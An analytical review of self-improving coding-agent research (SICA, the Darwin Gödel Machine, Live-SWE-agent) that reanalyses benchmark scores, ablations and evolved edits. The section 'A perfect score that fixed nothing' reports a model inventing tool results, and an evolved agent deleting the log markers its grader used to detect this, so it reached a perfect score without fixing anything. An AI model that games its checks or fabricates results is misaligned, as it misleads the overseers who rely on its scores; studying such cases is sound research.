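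Zhang and colleagues note that in April 2025, OpenHands, a hand-built agent, was the best open-source entry on SWE-bench Verified among those whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked. It solved 53.0% of the full benchmark with the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SICA's best score equals that, though on a tenth of the tasks and with some help from o3-mini. The loop started from a weak agent and seems to have recovered most of what human engineers had achieved with this model, but the run gives no evidence that it could go beyond them.

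## The Darwin Gödel Machine: method, curve and ablations

In SICA, the best agent always makes the next edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) instead picks the next editor at random from an archive of every agent that still works, so it sometimes picks a mediocre one. In its main run, on SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with parts of the method removed or changed, and none scored above 40%. These results suggest that self-editing and the archive both probably help, a weaker claim than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that both are essential to sustained gains.

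The base agent is even simpler than SICA's. It has a shell, a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files, and no sub-agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the second version) both edits the agents and solves the SWE-bench tasks. In the Polyglot runs, Claude still edits the agents, but o3-mini solves the tasks.

### One iteration, from parent to archive

Each iteration starts with a weighted draw. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has *n* working children gets the weight

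w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight *w* divided by the sum of all the weights in the archive. The first factor in *w* favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children.

Suppose agent A solves 20% of its tasks and has no working children, while agent B solves 50% and has four. A's weight is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.047. B's is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1, so B is about twice as likely to become the parent. Once B has ten working children, its weight drops to 0.045 and A becomes slightly more likely. Only agents that solve every task are excluded from selection.

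Luck in testing affects this draw. An agent that truly solves 30% of tasks could easily score 36% on a 60-task test, which would raise its weight by about two-thirds. Broken children don't count towards *n*, so an agent that keeps producing them is as likely as before to be picked again.

To choose what to improve, the system usually picks a random task that the parent failed and gives the details to o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. o1 reads the parent's code, the log of its attempt, its patch, and the hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue. The prompt includes an instruction that the improvement should not be specific to one issue or repository.

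o1 could use the hidden tests to pass on the answer to a search task. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that it had.

Some SWE-bench iterations start from a goal that the researchers wrote. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the logs that Zhang and colleagues released and lists three such goals, which concern attempts that end without a patch, randomness in the model's output, and conversations that exceed the model's context limit. The system considers the goals in turn and has a 25% chance of picking each one it reaches, provided that the parent has that problem (the randomness goal is always available). For a parent that qualifies for all three, only about 42% of draws select a failed task instead.

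Next, the parent implements the proposal in its own repository, just as it would resolve an issue in any other project. It receives o1's text but not the failed task that prompted it.

Testing happens in stages to save money. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that passes this check attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.

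On Polyglot, a child agent has to solve more than 40% of its first 10 tasks to reach the 50-task test. If those 10 are as hard as the rest, an agent that solves 38% of tasks on average would pass only about a third of the time. The filter may therefore keep some good agents from reaching the larger test.

A child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. Its score doesn't affect entry, but it does affect how often the child later becomes a parent.

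### What the agents cannot edit

The agents can change their own prompts, tools and control flow, but not the model's weights, the rule for choosing parents, the archive or the tests. Zhang and colleagues leave letting the agents change the search procedure to future work.

The agents also cannot change the diagnosis step. An agent from iteration 60 may have far better tools than the base agent, but its ideas still come from o1 with the same instructions. Any compounding therefore has to come from carrying out the ideas better, although the choice of parent affects the ideas a little because o1 reads that parent's code and log. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason why an agent could not do its own diagnosis. They used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time.

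Because of this restriction, the run with a fixed meta agent replaces only the agent that writes the code, so it can't measure the benefit of a system that also gets better at deciding what to change.

### The SWE-bench curve

Zhang and colleagues mark the individual records only on a chart, but their description of the winning lineage narrows down when the winner set the last one. At iterations 4 and 56, the lineage produced agents that scored below their parents. The second of these is an ancestor of the winner, so the winner must have appeared in the last 24 iterations. The best-so-far curve was therefore still rising late in the run, although one late record is little evidence of how much further it could have gone.

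Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer run would bring more gains. Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, is more confident and writes in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that such systems improve with more computing power. The main run shows one sign of diminishing returns. According to Rong He, the average effect of an edit fell by 2.1 percentage points for every ten generations.

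The two dips are the developers' main example of why an archive helps. Either dip could be due to chance, because each agent was tested only once. Rong He estimates that noise between test runs alone could change the difference between a parent's score and its child's by about 3 points. An archive is useful in either case, because it gives another chance both to agents that scored low by chance and to agents that were worse but had a promising design.

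Luck inflates the winner's 50.0% less than SICA's 53%, because the final stage has 200 tasks. If an agent reached that stage by scoring 10 points too high on the first 60 tasks through luck, that would add only 3 points to its score on all 200.

The 200 tasks are a narrow sample, though. The published list has 153 tasks from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx, 22 from the astronomy library Astropy, and none from the benchmark's other nine projects. The mix also changes between stages. Sphinx tasks make up 42% of the first 60 but 12.5% of the full 200. An agent that does better on Django than on Sphinx would therefore score higher at the last stage, even if its code stayed the same.

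The search used all 200 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report no score on the other 300 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They also tested the winner on Polyglot, where it again beat the base agent. The most useful outside comparison is again the hand-built agent OpenHands. With the same model, it solved 51.0% of the DGM's 200 tasks, two tasks more than the DGM's winner. As with SICA, the search produced an agent roughly as good as what human engineers had built, but not better.

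### On Polyglot, a third of the gain disappears

| Polyglot | Base agent | Best agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-task search set | 14.0% | 38.0% | 24.0 points |
| Full benchmark (225 tasks) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 points |

The gain is 7.5 points, or almost a third, smaller on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the search selected the winning agent by its score on the 50 tasks.

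The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so even 16.5 points probably somewhat overstates the gain on held-out tasks. If both agents repeated their search-set scores, the base agent solved 7 of the 50 search tasks and 25 of the 175 others, while the winner solved 19 and 50. On the tasks that the search never used, that would be a rise from 14.3% to 28.6%, or about 14 points.

Polyglot is also the only benchmark on which Zhang and colleagues repeated the search. Three runs ended at an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, and the average and standard deviation are consistent with final scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. If those were the scores, the published run had the lowest of the three.

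The repeats are good evidence that the result was not a fluke. However, all three scores come from winning agents tested on the search set, so the same selection effect probably inflated them. How similar the three agents' scores would be on the full benchmark is unknown.

### Three ablations

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three altered versions, each with one reported run per benchmark. In the first, the base agent edits every descendant, which imitates the fixed meta agent of Meta Agent Search. The second has no archive and always continues from the latest agent that works. The third is greedy and always uses the best agent so far as the parent. SICA does the same, but its ranking of agents also includes cost and time.

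| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Edits that produce a working agent (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The run without an archive did worst, improving by only 3 points on SWE-bench and not at all on Polyglot. But removing the archive this way also removed any preference for better agents, because a working child replaced its parent even if it scored far lower.

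The greedy version restores that preference and scores about 16 points higher on both benchmarks, which closes roughly two-thirds of the gap to the full DGM. The freedom to return to weaker agents can account for at most the remaining 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 points (only four tasks) on Polyglot.

### Is self-editing essential?

With the fixed meta agent, the score still rose from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 28% on Polyglot. About 60% of the DGM's gain on each benchmark was therefore possible without self-editing, so "essential" is too strong. Zhang and colleagues add that the gains in this version tapered off quickly, so their claim is partly about what would happen in a longer run.

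The best evidence that self-editing helps comes from Polyglot. If the three full runs ended at 38%, 42% and 42%, each beat the fixed meta agent by at least 10 points. The comparison would be much stronger if the runs with the fixed meta agent had also been repeated. SWE-bench has only one run of each version.

Self-editing might help by raising the share of new agents that work. On SWE-bench, the full DGM produced about 41 working agents in 80 attempts, and the version with the fixed meta agent produced about 26. Rong He split the runs in half and found that the share of working agents rose from 43% in the first half to 55% in the second when agents edited themselves, but fell from 42% to 23% when the base agent did the editing. On Polyglot, the overall share was 75% for the full DGM and 23% for the version with the fixed meta agent.

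A likely reason is that the base agent can only overwrite whole files, so it can break more as its descendants accumulate code. Agents that edit themselves can instead use their improved editing tools. Agents also edited themselves in the run without an archive, but only 32.5% of attempts in that run worked. Self-editing seems to help in this way only when the search also finds better agents to do the editing.

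The edits themselves don't seem to get better. Working edits raised the SWE-bench score by an average of 1.1 points in the full DGM run and lowered it by an average of 0.7 points in the run with the fixed meta agent. Individual edits varied by about 7 points in both runs, so with only 39 and 24 edits respectively, this difference could easily be chance. Rong He also found no sign that agents with higher scores made more valuable edits.

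This only partly supports the DGM's underlying assumption that a better coding agent is also better at improving itself. Better agents appear to break their own code less often, which can speed up a search. But the share of working children cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 43% can multiply the number of usable agents by at most about 2.3.

### Useful edits without useful aim

Each proposal starts from one task that the parent failed, but there is no sign that the resulting edits fix that task more often than the parent's other failures. Because the task is chosen at random, the other failures serve as a control group. Across 145 edits from six runs on the two benchmarks, the child solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points.

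The diagnosis may still be useful, because the prompt asks o1 for a general improvement, and an edit that helps equally with all failures would show no difference in this test. But on SWE-bench, edits that started from a failed task gained an average of 0.33 points, no more than the 0.34 gained by edits that started from one of the researchers' written goals.

A typical SWE-bench edit in the full DGM run fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. The best score still rose by 30 points because some edits did much better than average and their benefits passed to later generations. After allowing for noise, Rong He estimates that the true effects of edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. If the average effect is zero and the effects follow a bell curve, about one edit in six adds more than 6.4 points. A lineage with five edits of 6.4 points each would climb from 20% to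 52%.

To test this explanation, Rong He simulated the runs with edits whose true effects averaged zero. The simulation used the DGM's selection rules and the shares of working children from the actual runs.

| SWE-bench run | Observed best score | Median of simulated runs | Middle 90% of simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed meta agent | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
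| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection alone can therefore produce all three results. This differs from the best-of-many effect because the simulated edits really change the agents, and the search keeps building on the ones that turn out well.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the spread and noise in the simulation come from the same runs that it reproduces. The simulation shows that the curve can rise even if edits don't help on average, but it can't show that the real edits had no average benefit. The run without an archive puts an upper limit on that benefit. Under Rong He's assumptions, an average gain of more than about half a point per edit would have pushed that run's best score above the 23% it reached.

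The simulated full DGM beats the simulated fixed meta agent by 7 points because it produces more working agents, even though the average edit leaves the score unchanged in both. The wide ranges in the simulation also suggest that an 11-point gap between two single runs could be luck. The three Polyglot runs varied much less, so the simulation may overstate how much real runs differ, at least on that benchmark.

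### Twice the budget

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the runs with a fixed meta agent and without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Each run had 80 iterations, but a working child agent costs far more to test than a broken one. One 60-task test costs about $350, so the DGM's 15 extra working agents account for roughly $5,000 of the difference. Strong agents also take the 200-task test and tend to cost more per task.

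For the cost of one DGM run, the fixed meta agent could be run twice. If the simulated scores follow a bell curve, the better of the two runs would reach about 49% on average, just below the DGM's score. Spending the same money on a single longer run would probably work less well, because the fixed meta agent produced fewer and fewer working children.

Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable, even at a higher cost, to one that stagnates. This argument depends on knowing which method stagnates, and the runs don't establish that, because the fixed meta agent had only one run of 80 iterations on each benchmark. They also expect costs to fall as models improve, and note that companies pay expert engineers to build leading agents by hand. These two points help justify the expense of the DGM, but they don't make the comparison with the cheaper versions fairer.

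Cost justifies the missing repeats on SWE-bench better than on Polyglot. A 60-task Polyglot test costs about $5, so testing 80 agents costs at most $400, plus the cost of the editing. A project that spent $22,000 on a single search could have afforded two more runs of each altered version, which would have shown whether the gaps in the ablation table persist across runs.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the frozen model limits the system. They expect further progress to require better reasoning and more efficient use of computing power, and suggest that future agents could rewrite their own model's training script. The SWE-bench run was too short to show where the limit lies for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 17% of the failures in that run had a visible cause in the scaffold, such as an empty patch or a conversation that outgrew the context limit. Better tools or prompts might also have prevented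 some of the others.

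## What the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive contains

The best SWE-bench agent differs from the base agent by six edits. Most fix weaknesses in the base agent, such as having to rewrite a whole file to change one line. The last two make the agent attempt each task three times and choose the best result. All six edits use ideas that were familiar before the run.

Zhang and colleagues print these edits in full in an appendix, along with four edits from the best Polyglot agent. They also released a repository with the base agent and links to the model logs from their experiments.

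### Six edits from 20% to 50%

| Order | Edit | Effect | SWE-bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (base agent) | | 20.0% |
| 1 | Patch check | Tries again if the patch changes no source code | on a chart only |
| 2 | Viewing by line | Shows selected lines of a file | on a chart only |
| 3 | String replacement | Changes one passage instead of the whole file | 40.5% |
| 4 | Conversation summary | Lets a task continue after the context limit | on a chart only |
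| 5 | Three candidates | Makes three attempts and picks one | on a chart only |
| 6 | Use of earlier attempts | Shows each new attempt the previous patches and their test results | 50.0% |

The first three edits produced about two-thirds of the total gain. The agent with string replacement was number 24 in the run, so the lineage's dip at iteration 4 must have followed edit 1 or 2, and its dip at iteration 56 edit 4 or 5.

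### Repairs to the base agent

To change one line of a 1,000-line file with the base agent's editor, the agent has to write about 10,000 tokens (at roughly 10 tokens per line) and reproduce the other 999 lines without a mistake.

Edit 2 lets the model view a range of lines, such as 200 to 240. This adds convenience more than ability, because the base agent's shell tool description already suggested a command for doing so. The agent could also have changed single lines through the shell, so the weakness was in the editor and not strictly in the agent.

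Edit 3 replaces the overwrite command with one called `str_replace`. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the editor makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. If `return None` occurs five times, for example, the model gets an error message with that count and has to quote more of the surrounding code.

This command was already in an editing tool that Anthropic released for Claude in October 2024, with the same name and the same names for its two inputs. The search restored a feature that was standard for this model but missing from the base agent's editor.

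Edit 1 makes the agent try again if its patch is empty or changes only test files, up to three attempts in total. It recognises test files by the start or end of their path, for example a path that begins with `tests/`. This works for Django, but Astropy keeps its tests in folders deeper inside the project, so the agent can accept a patch that changes only Astropy's tests.

Edit 4 handles conversations that exceed the model's context limit. The base agent did not handle the resulting error. After the edit, the agent has the model summarise everything except the last two messages and then continues.

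The summary request can contain most of the conversation that was too long in the first place, so it may fail for the same reason. If it does, the code keeps only the first message and the last two. According to a comment in the code, tool results are kept unchanged, but this is true only of results in the last two messages. Continuing with a poor record of earlier work is probably still better than stopping.

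### Three attempts instead of one

After edit 5, the agent attempts every task three times, starting each time from the original code. It runs the project's existing tests on each valid patch, then calls a language model to compare the patches and test reports and choose the best patch.

The researchers had supplied much of this code. The base agent already included functions that score a test report and break ties between patches, and instructions for running existing tests. The edit connected these parts and put them in a loop.

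Edit 6 adds the earlier patches and their test results to the prompt for the next attempt, so the model can avoid a failed approach or repair a patch that nearly worked. The agent now picks the patch with the best test score and asks a model to choose only if there is a tie.

These two edits add far more to the cost of each task than the editor repairs do. Three attempts take roughly three times as many model calls as one, and running the tests takes additional calls. Zhang and colleagues confirm that better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

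The score rose by 9.5 points over edits 4 to 6. If each attempt had an independent 40.5% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed on about 79% of tasks. The winning agent reached only 50.0%, probably because the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and the agent doesn't always choose the right patch.

It is unclear how much of the 9.5 points came from the extra attempts. Zhang and colleagues did not test agent 24 with three plain attempts and the same selection step, and they did not remove the six edits one at a time. Testing the base agent with a standard editor as its only change would also have been a useful control.

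None of the six printed edits is one of the "truly novel solutions" that Sakana AI writes the archive helps the system find. Two hand-made designs in Meta Agent Search's starting archive, Self-consistency and Self-Refine, already used several answers and repeated revision. The result is useful because the system found, implemented and combined these improvements without a programmer choosing among them.

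An agent can also benefit from its earlier edits when it changes its own code again. The same main function handles ordinary tasks and self-editing, so an agent with edit 5 appears to make three attempts at changing its own code too. The sixth edit may therefore have been the best of three candidates.

### One feature, two implementations

Agents 6 and 24 both came from proposals to let the editor change part of a file. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to argue that an archive helps by letting the search try the same idea in several ways.

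Agent 6 kept the overwrite command and added two other modes. In one, the model gives a line number and the new content. In the other, it gives an old piece of text and a new one, and the editor replaces every occurrence of the old text. Changing 42 to 100 would therefore also turn 1420 into 11000.

Agent 6's editor compares the file before and after a change, and doesn't save the change if the first three or last three lines differ too much. The check was meant to protect the surrounding code, but it would often block ordinary edits, such as adding a function at the end of a file. Overwriting the whole file remained the default.

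Agent 24's version is simpler and harder to misuse. It has only one way to change an existing file, and it rejects any change whose location is ambiguous.

The 17-point gap can't be attributed entirely to these differences. Agent 24 could already view files by line, while agent 6's edit started from the base editor. The scores also come from different tests, since 23.3% matches 14 of 60 tasks and 40.5% matches 81 of 200.

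To qualify for the 200-task test, agent 24 had to solve at least 25 of the first 60 tasks, which is 11 more than agent 6 solved. A gap of 11 tasks is a little over two standard errors, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it.

The printed proposals for the two agents also seem to be swapped. The one listed for agent 6 describes string replacement, which agent 24 has, and the one listed for agent 24 describes editing by line or token, which agent 6 has. The code is therefore a better guide to what each agent was asked to do.

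### Four edits on Polyglot

The best Polyglot agent has four edits, in this order:

1. The agent makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each, and gives the model a summary of the results before the next.
2. The editor gains viewing by line, string replacement, insertion of text, and undo.
3. Inserted text goes in one line further down.
4. The test summary gains details such as the names of failed tests, error messages and advice for the next attempt.

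Zhang and colleagues give no scores in the text for the intermediate agents. In the Polyglot lineage, retrying came first, whereas the SWE-bench lineage got a better editor before it began generating multiple candidates. The Polyglot order makes sense because a typical Polyglot task has a single short file, which is easy to overwrite.

The agent can't see the grading tests, so it has to rely on tests that it writes or finds with the exercise. If no attempt passes all of these tests, the agent submits its last attempt, even if an earlier one passed more.

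The third edit seems to have made the editor worse. Text inserted at line 1 used to go to the top of the file, but now it goes below the first line, and the insert command can no longer put anything above that line. The edit stayed in the best agent's lineage, perhaps because the agent could still use the other commands. An edit's presence in that lineage is therefore weak evidence that it was useful.

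### The same agents with other models

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the model in the base agent and in the best agent for each benchmark, without rerunning the search. The table includes the original models for comparison.

| Benchmark | Model | Base agent | Best agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
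| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

The 40.5-point gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the largest in the table. This newer model did no better than its predecessor in the base agent, but it solved 19 more of the 200 tasks than its predecessor in the evolved agent. The base agent evidently kept the newer model from performing as well as it could. The gain is good evidence that the repairs help more than one model, but it also shows how poor the starting point was.

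With o3-mini, the evolved agent solved 20 more tasks than the base agent. This gain is probably real, but it is only a third as large as the one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these SWE-bench tests use the 200 tasks from the search, so they test the agent with new models but not on new tasks.

On Polyglot, the two Claude models each solved about three more of the 225 tasks, which could easily be luck. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the base agent raised the score by 17.8 points, slightly more than the gain from the whole search with o3-mini.

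One possible explanation is that the Polyglot edits mainly compensate for a weakness of o3-mini. If o3-mini often stopped before writing a working solution, a loop that runs tests and tries again would help a lot. If Claude's first attempt usually passed the tests available to the agent, the loop would stop there and the evolved agent would behave much like the base agent. The released logs might be enough to check this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing so.

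### The same agents on other tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested each winner on the other benchmark. The SWE-bench winner solved 65 of 225 Polyglot tasks (28.9%), compared with 14.2% for the base agent. The agent developed on Polyglot itself solved only four more. Because the SWE-bench search never used these tasks, this result is the best evidence that some of the edits are useful more generally.

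Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The Polyglot winner raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. That is a gain of nine tasks out of 200, which could be luck, while the SWE-bench winner gained 60.

This is surprising, because the Polyglot winner also has string replacement and viewing by line, the features that agent 24 had when it scored 40.5%. Unlike agent 24, the Polyglot winner kept the overwrite command, as did agent 6, which scored 23.3%. Removing the overwrite command may have mattered as much as adding string replacement, since a model that can still overwrite whole files may continue to do so. But the agents also differ in other ways, and the Polyglot winner's testing loop may work poorly on large projects. A simple test would be to delete the overwrite command from the Polyglot winner and agent 6 and run them again.

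Zhang and colleagues also repeated the Polyglot search with only Python tasks. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search and somewhat worse on the other languages, where it still clearly beat the base agent and Aider. This is consistent with the kind of edits the search finds, such as retrying and replacing text, which work in any language.

The best SWE-bench agent's edits also helped with two other models and on another benchmark. The best Polyglot agent gained almost nothing with either Claude model and little on SWE-bench. Sakana AI's description of the improvements as "fundamental and broadly transferable" is therefore partly right for the SWE-bench agent, but does not hold for the system's results in general.

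Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in their appendix, where they expect some adaptation to each kind of task. They suggest that searching over a large, varied set of tasks could produce a more general agent. They note that stronger models have allowed simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks, but argue that complex real-world tasks will still need parts such as external memory and advanced tools.

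### A perfect score that fixed nothing

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same search to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long conversations, the model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without using the tool. For example, it could write that all tests had passed when none had run. Later steps relied on the false result.

The new score measured how well an agent prevented this. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted the text as an imitation. On each task, an agent could earn one point for avoiding imitations and, if it did, a second for using tools in every model call. Each agent attempted only three tasks, because Zhang and colleagues expected the fault to recur across tasks.

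Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67 by recording tool use more carefully and deleting imitated tool results from the model's text. Zhang and colleagues judge this a partial but genuine improvement.

Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits without solving the problem of invented results. Its second edit removed the log markers that the scoring program used to detect them, although the instructions had said not to change the markers. The model could then go on inventing results without losing points. A best-so-far curve would have risen from 1.67 to 2.0 at that edit, even though the score no longer measured the problem.

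Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, and report that such edits were more common when the agents could see it. They found this edit by reading the code changes, which the archive preserves for every agent. The score was vulnerable because it depended on log entries that the agent's own code produced. On SWE-bench, the agent cannot edit the tests that grade a patch, so removing a log entry cannot turn a failed task into a solved one.

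## Live-SWE-agent: building tools while solving a task

Live-SWE-agent (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes its own tools while fixing a bug and loses them when the task ends. It has no search phase, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searched for two weeks to produce a better agent. With four models from 2025, Live-SWE-agent solved 3 to 5 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the same models did with a plain shell. Another group repeated the comparison with five newer models and found no gain on average.

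### A hundred lines of code and a longer prompt

The starting agent is mini-SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold of about 100 lines. It runs one shell command at a time, with a limit of 250 steps and $3 per task. It has no dedicated file editor or search tool, only standard shell commands such as `grep` and `sed`.

Xia and colleagues keep this loop and change two pieces of text. They add a section on tools to the initial prompt, instructing the agent to write Python scripts that run from the command line and print informative messages. They tell it to write at least a simple editing tool, and that tools don't have to be general as long as they help with the current task.

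The other change is to the message that returns each command's output. It now ends with a request for the agent to review its work so far and decide whether a new tool would help. If the output is 10,000 characters or longer, the agent instead sees only the beginning and end, with advice to use a narrower command or write a tool that shows selected lines.

A tool is a file, so the agent can create and run one with ordinary shell commands. Users only have to install mini-SWE-agent and load a different configuration file, according to the project's README (OpenAutoCoder, *Live-SWE-agent*, 2025). Xia and colleagues describe the agent as evolving its own scaffold, but it only adds tools. The prompt, the loop and the reflection message stay as the researchers wrote them.

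### From the first command to a fix

One SWE-Bench Pro task comes from Navidrome, a music server written mostly in Go. Xia and colleagues show parts of a tool that the agent wrote for this task and report the outcome. The other steps described here are reconstructed from the workflow in the prompt.

The agent would start by listing the project's files, reading the relevant ones and writing the small editor called for in the prompt. It would then need to find where the code defines a data structure, which functions use it and what each file imports. With the shell alone, each of these would take a separate search.

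The agent wrote `go_analyzer.py` to answer them. The script takes a command and a file name, and finds definitions, uses of a name, and imports by matching text patterns based on Go's grammar. The agent saved it in the system's temporary folder, which also keeps it out of the patch, because the submission command collects every new file in the project.

After finding the relevant code, the agent would edit it, rerun a script that reproduces the problem, and submit. Its patch solved the issue, which the best earlier agent had failed to do. One success doesn't show that the tool was the reason, since another attempt with the plain shell might also have worked.

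Xia and colleagues argue that the agent could not have prepared all its tools in advance. In a task from Open Library, a book catalogue, the test records were in MARC, a library format for catalogue data. The agent wrote a script that prints a record's language fields in readable form. The need for this script only becomes clear after some work on the task.

### What remains after the task

Live-SWE-agent keeps only the patch from each task, so the agent that starts the 500th task is identical to the one that started the first. It therefore has no lineage, archive or improvement curve across generations. The benchmark score is an average over 500 separate sessions.

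When an agent discards its tools after a task, no later agent can build on them, so gains can't compound beyond that task. This is a larger loss than the steps spent writing tools again. Suppose a search tool takes three steps to write and saves one step per use. An agent that uses it ten times saves seven steps overall, even if it then discards the tool. Keeping the tool would save only three more steps on the next task.

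Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as turning experience into accumulated gains through updates that the system commits to its model or scaffold. By that definition, Live-SWE-agent's self-improvement lasts for one task at most.

Xia and colleagues propose saving useful tools and lessons as Skills, Anthropic's format for instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. They also suggest letting the agent edit its prompt and workflow, but they tested neither idea.

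*PILOT in the Loop* (2026) tests a similar approach, in which a supervisor agent watches a worker and turns its successful procedures and failures into skills for later attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the best pass rate rose by 14.6 points with the model GLM-5.1 and 12.4 points with Kimi-K2.6. However, the agents repeated the same tasks in every iteration, and these figures come from the best iteration, so they don't show how much the skills would help on new tasks. Tokens written per task also fell by more than 40%, which is less likely to be due to chance.

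### Scores beside the plain shell

The table shows the results on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% ($0.04) | 63.0% ($0.05) | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% ($0.28) | 68.4% ($0.27) | 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% ($0.56) | 75.4% ($0.68) | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% ($0.46) | 77.4% ($0.48) | 3.2 |

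Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so any one of these four gains could be luck, but all four together probably aren't. Xia and colleagues reused published baseline results where they could instead of rerunning mini-SWE-agent, so differences in software versions or test environments may account for part of the gap.

OpenAutoCoder later reported a score of 79.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 but gave no score for that model in mini-SWE-agent, so the result can't show how much the tools contributed. The score is also close to the limit of about 84% that the benchmark's flawed tasks impose.

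Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at $0.73 per task. Xia and colleagues compare this with 43.6% for the same model in SWE-agent, but list no cost for SWE-agent. That scaffold has nearly 7,000 lines of code and hand-made tools for viewing and editing files. Live-SWE-agent starts with a plain shell, so matching SWE-agent is a good result, but because the scaffolds differ, the comparison doesn't show what the self-made tools added.

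Xia and colleagues ran both scaffolds on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. The score rose from 40% to 46%, a gain of three tasks, and the cost rose from $0.59 to $0.66.

### With newer models, the gain disappears

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison on SWE-Bench Pro. It tests both scaffolds with five recent models on the Python bug-fixing tasks in SWE-Bench Verified (436 tasks) and Pro (107 tasks).

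| Model | Verified: mini | Verified: Live | Pro: mini | Pro: Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.4% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 72.2% | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 72.7% | 48.6% | 55.1% |
| Average | 73.7% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Average cost per task | $0.23 | $0.22 | $0.52 | $0.40 |

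On Verified, Live-SWE-agent beat the plain shell with only one of the five models. On Pro, it did better with three models and worse with two, but with 107 tasks, even a 6-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Its clearest benefit is lower cost on Pro.

Guo and colleagues used both scaffolds as baselines for their own agent, so they had a reason to hope both would score low, but no obvious reason to favour one over the other. Newer models may handle the shell well enough that an editor they write themselves adds nothing, or the reminder after every step may distract them. The tools may also help more with requests for new features, which Guo and colleagues left out.

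A better scaffold could still have helped these models. SWE-Doctor, which Guo and colleagues designed by hand, writes several tests that reproduce the bug, runs them in a debugger and passes the findings to mini-SWE-agent. It averaged 59.4% on the Pro tasks, at $0.64 each. When the models were invited to write their own tools, they did not produce anything as useful.

### The reminder after each step

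Xia and colleagues tested the two changes to the text on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Version | Solved | Tools per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool creation (mini-SWE-agent) | 62% | 0 |
| Tool instructions, no reflection | 64% | 2.92 |
| Tool instructions and reflection | 76% | 3.28 |

The instructions led to almost three tools per task but only one more solved task. Adding the reminder led to six more solved tasks, although the agent wrote only slightly more tools. Xia and colleagues think the reminder leads the agent to write tools better suited to the issue. The reminder may instead help because it makes the model stop and review its work. The obvious control would have been a reminder to review progress with no mention of tools.

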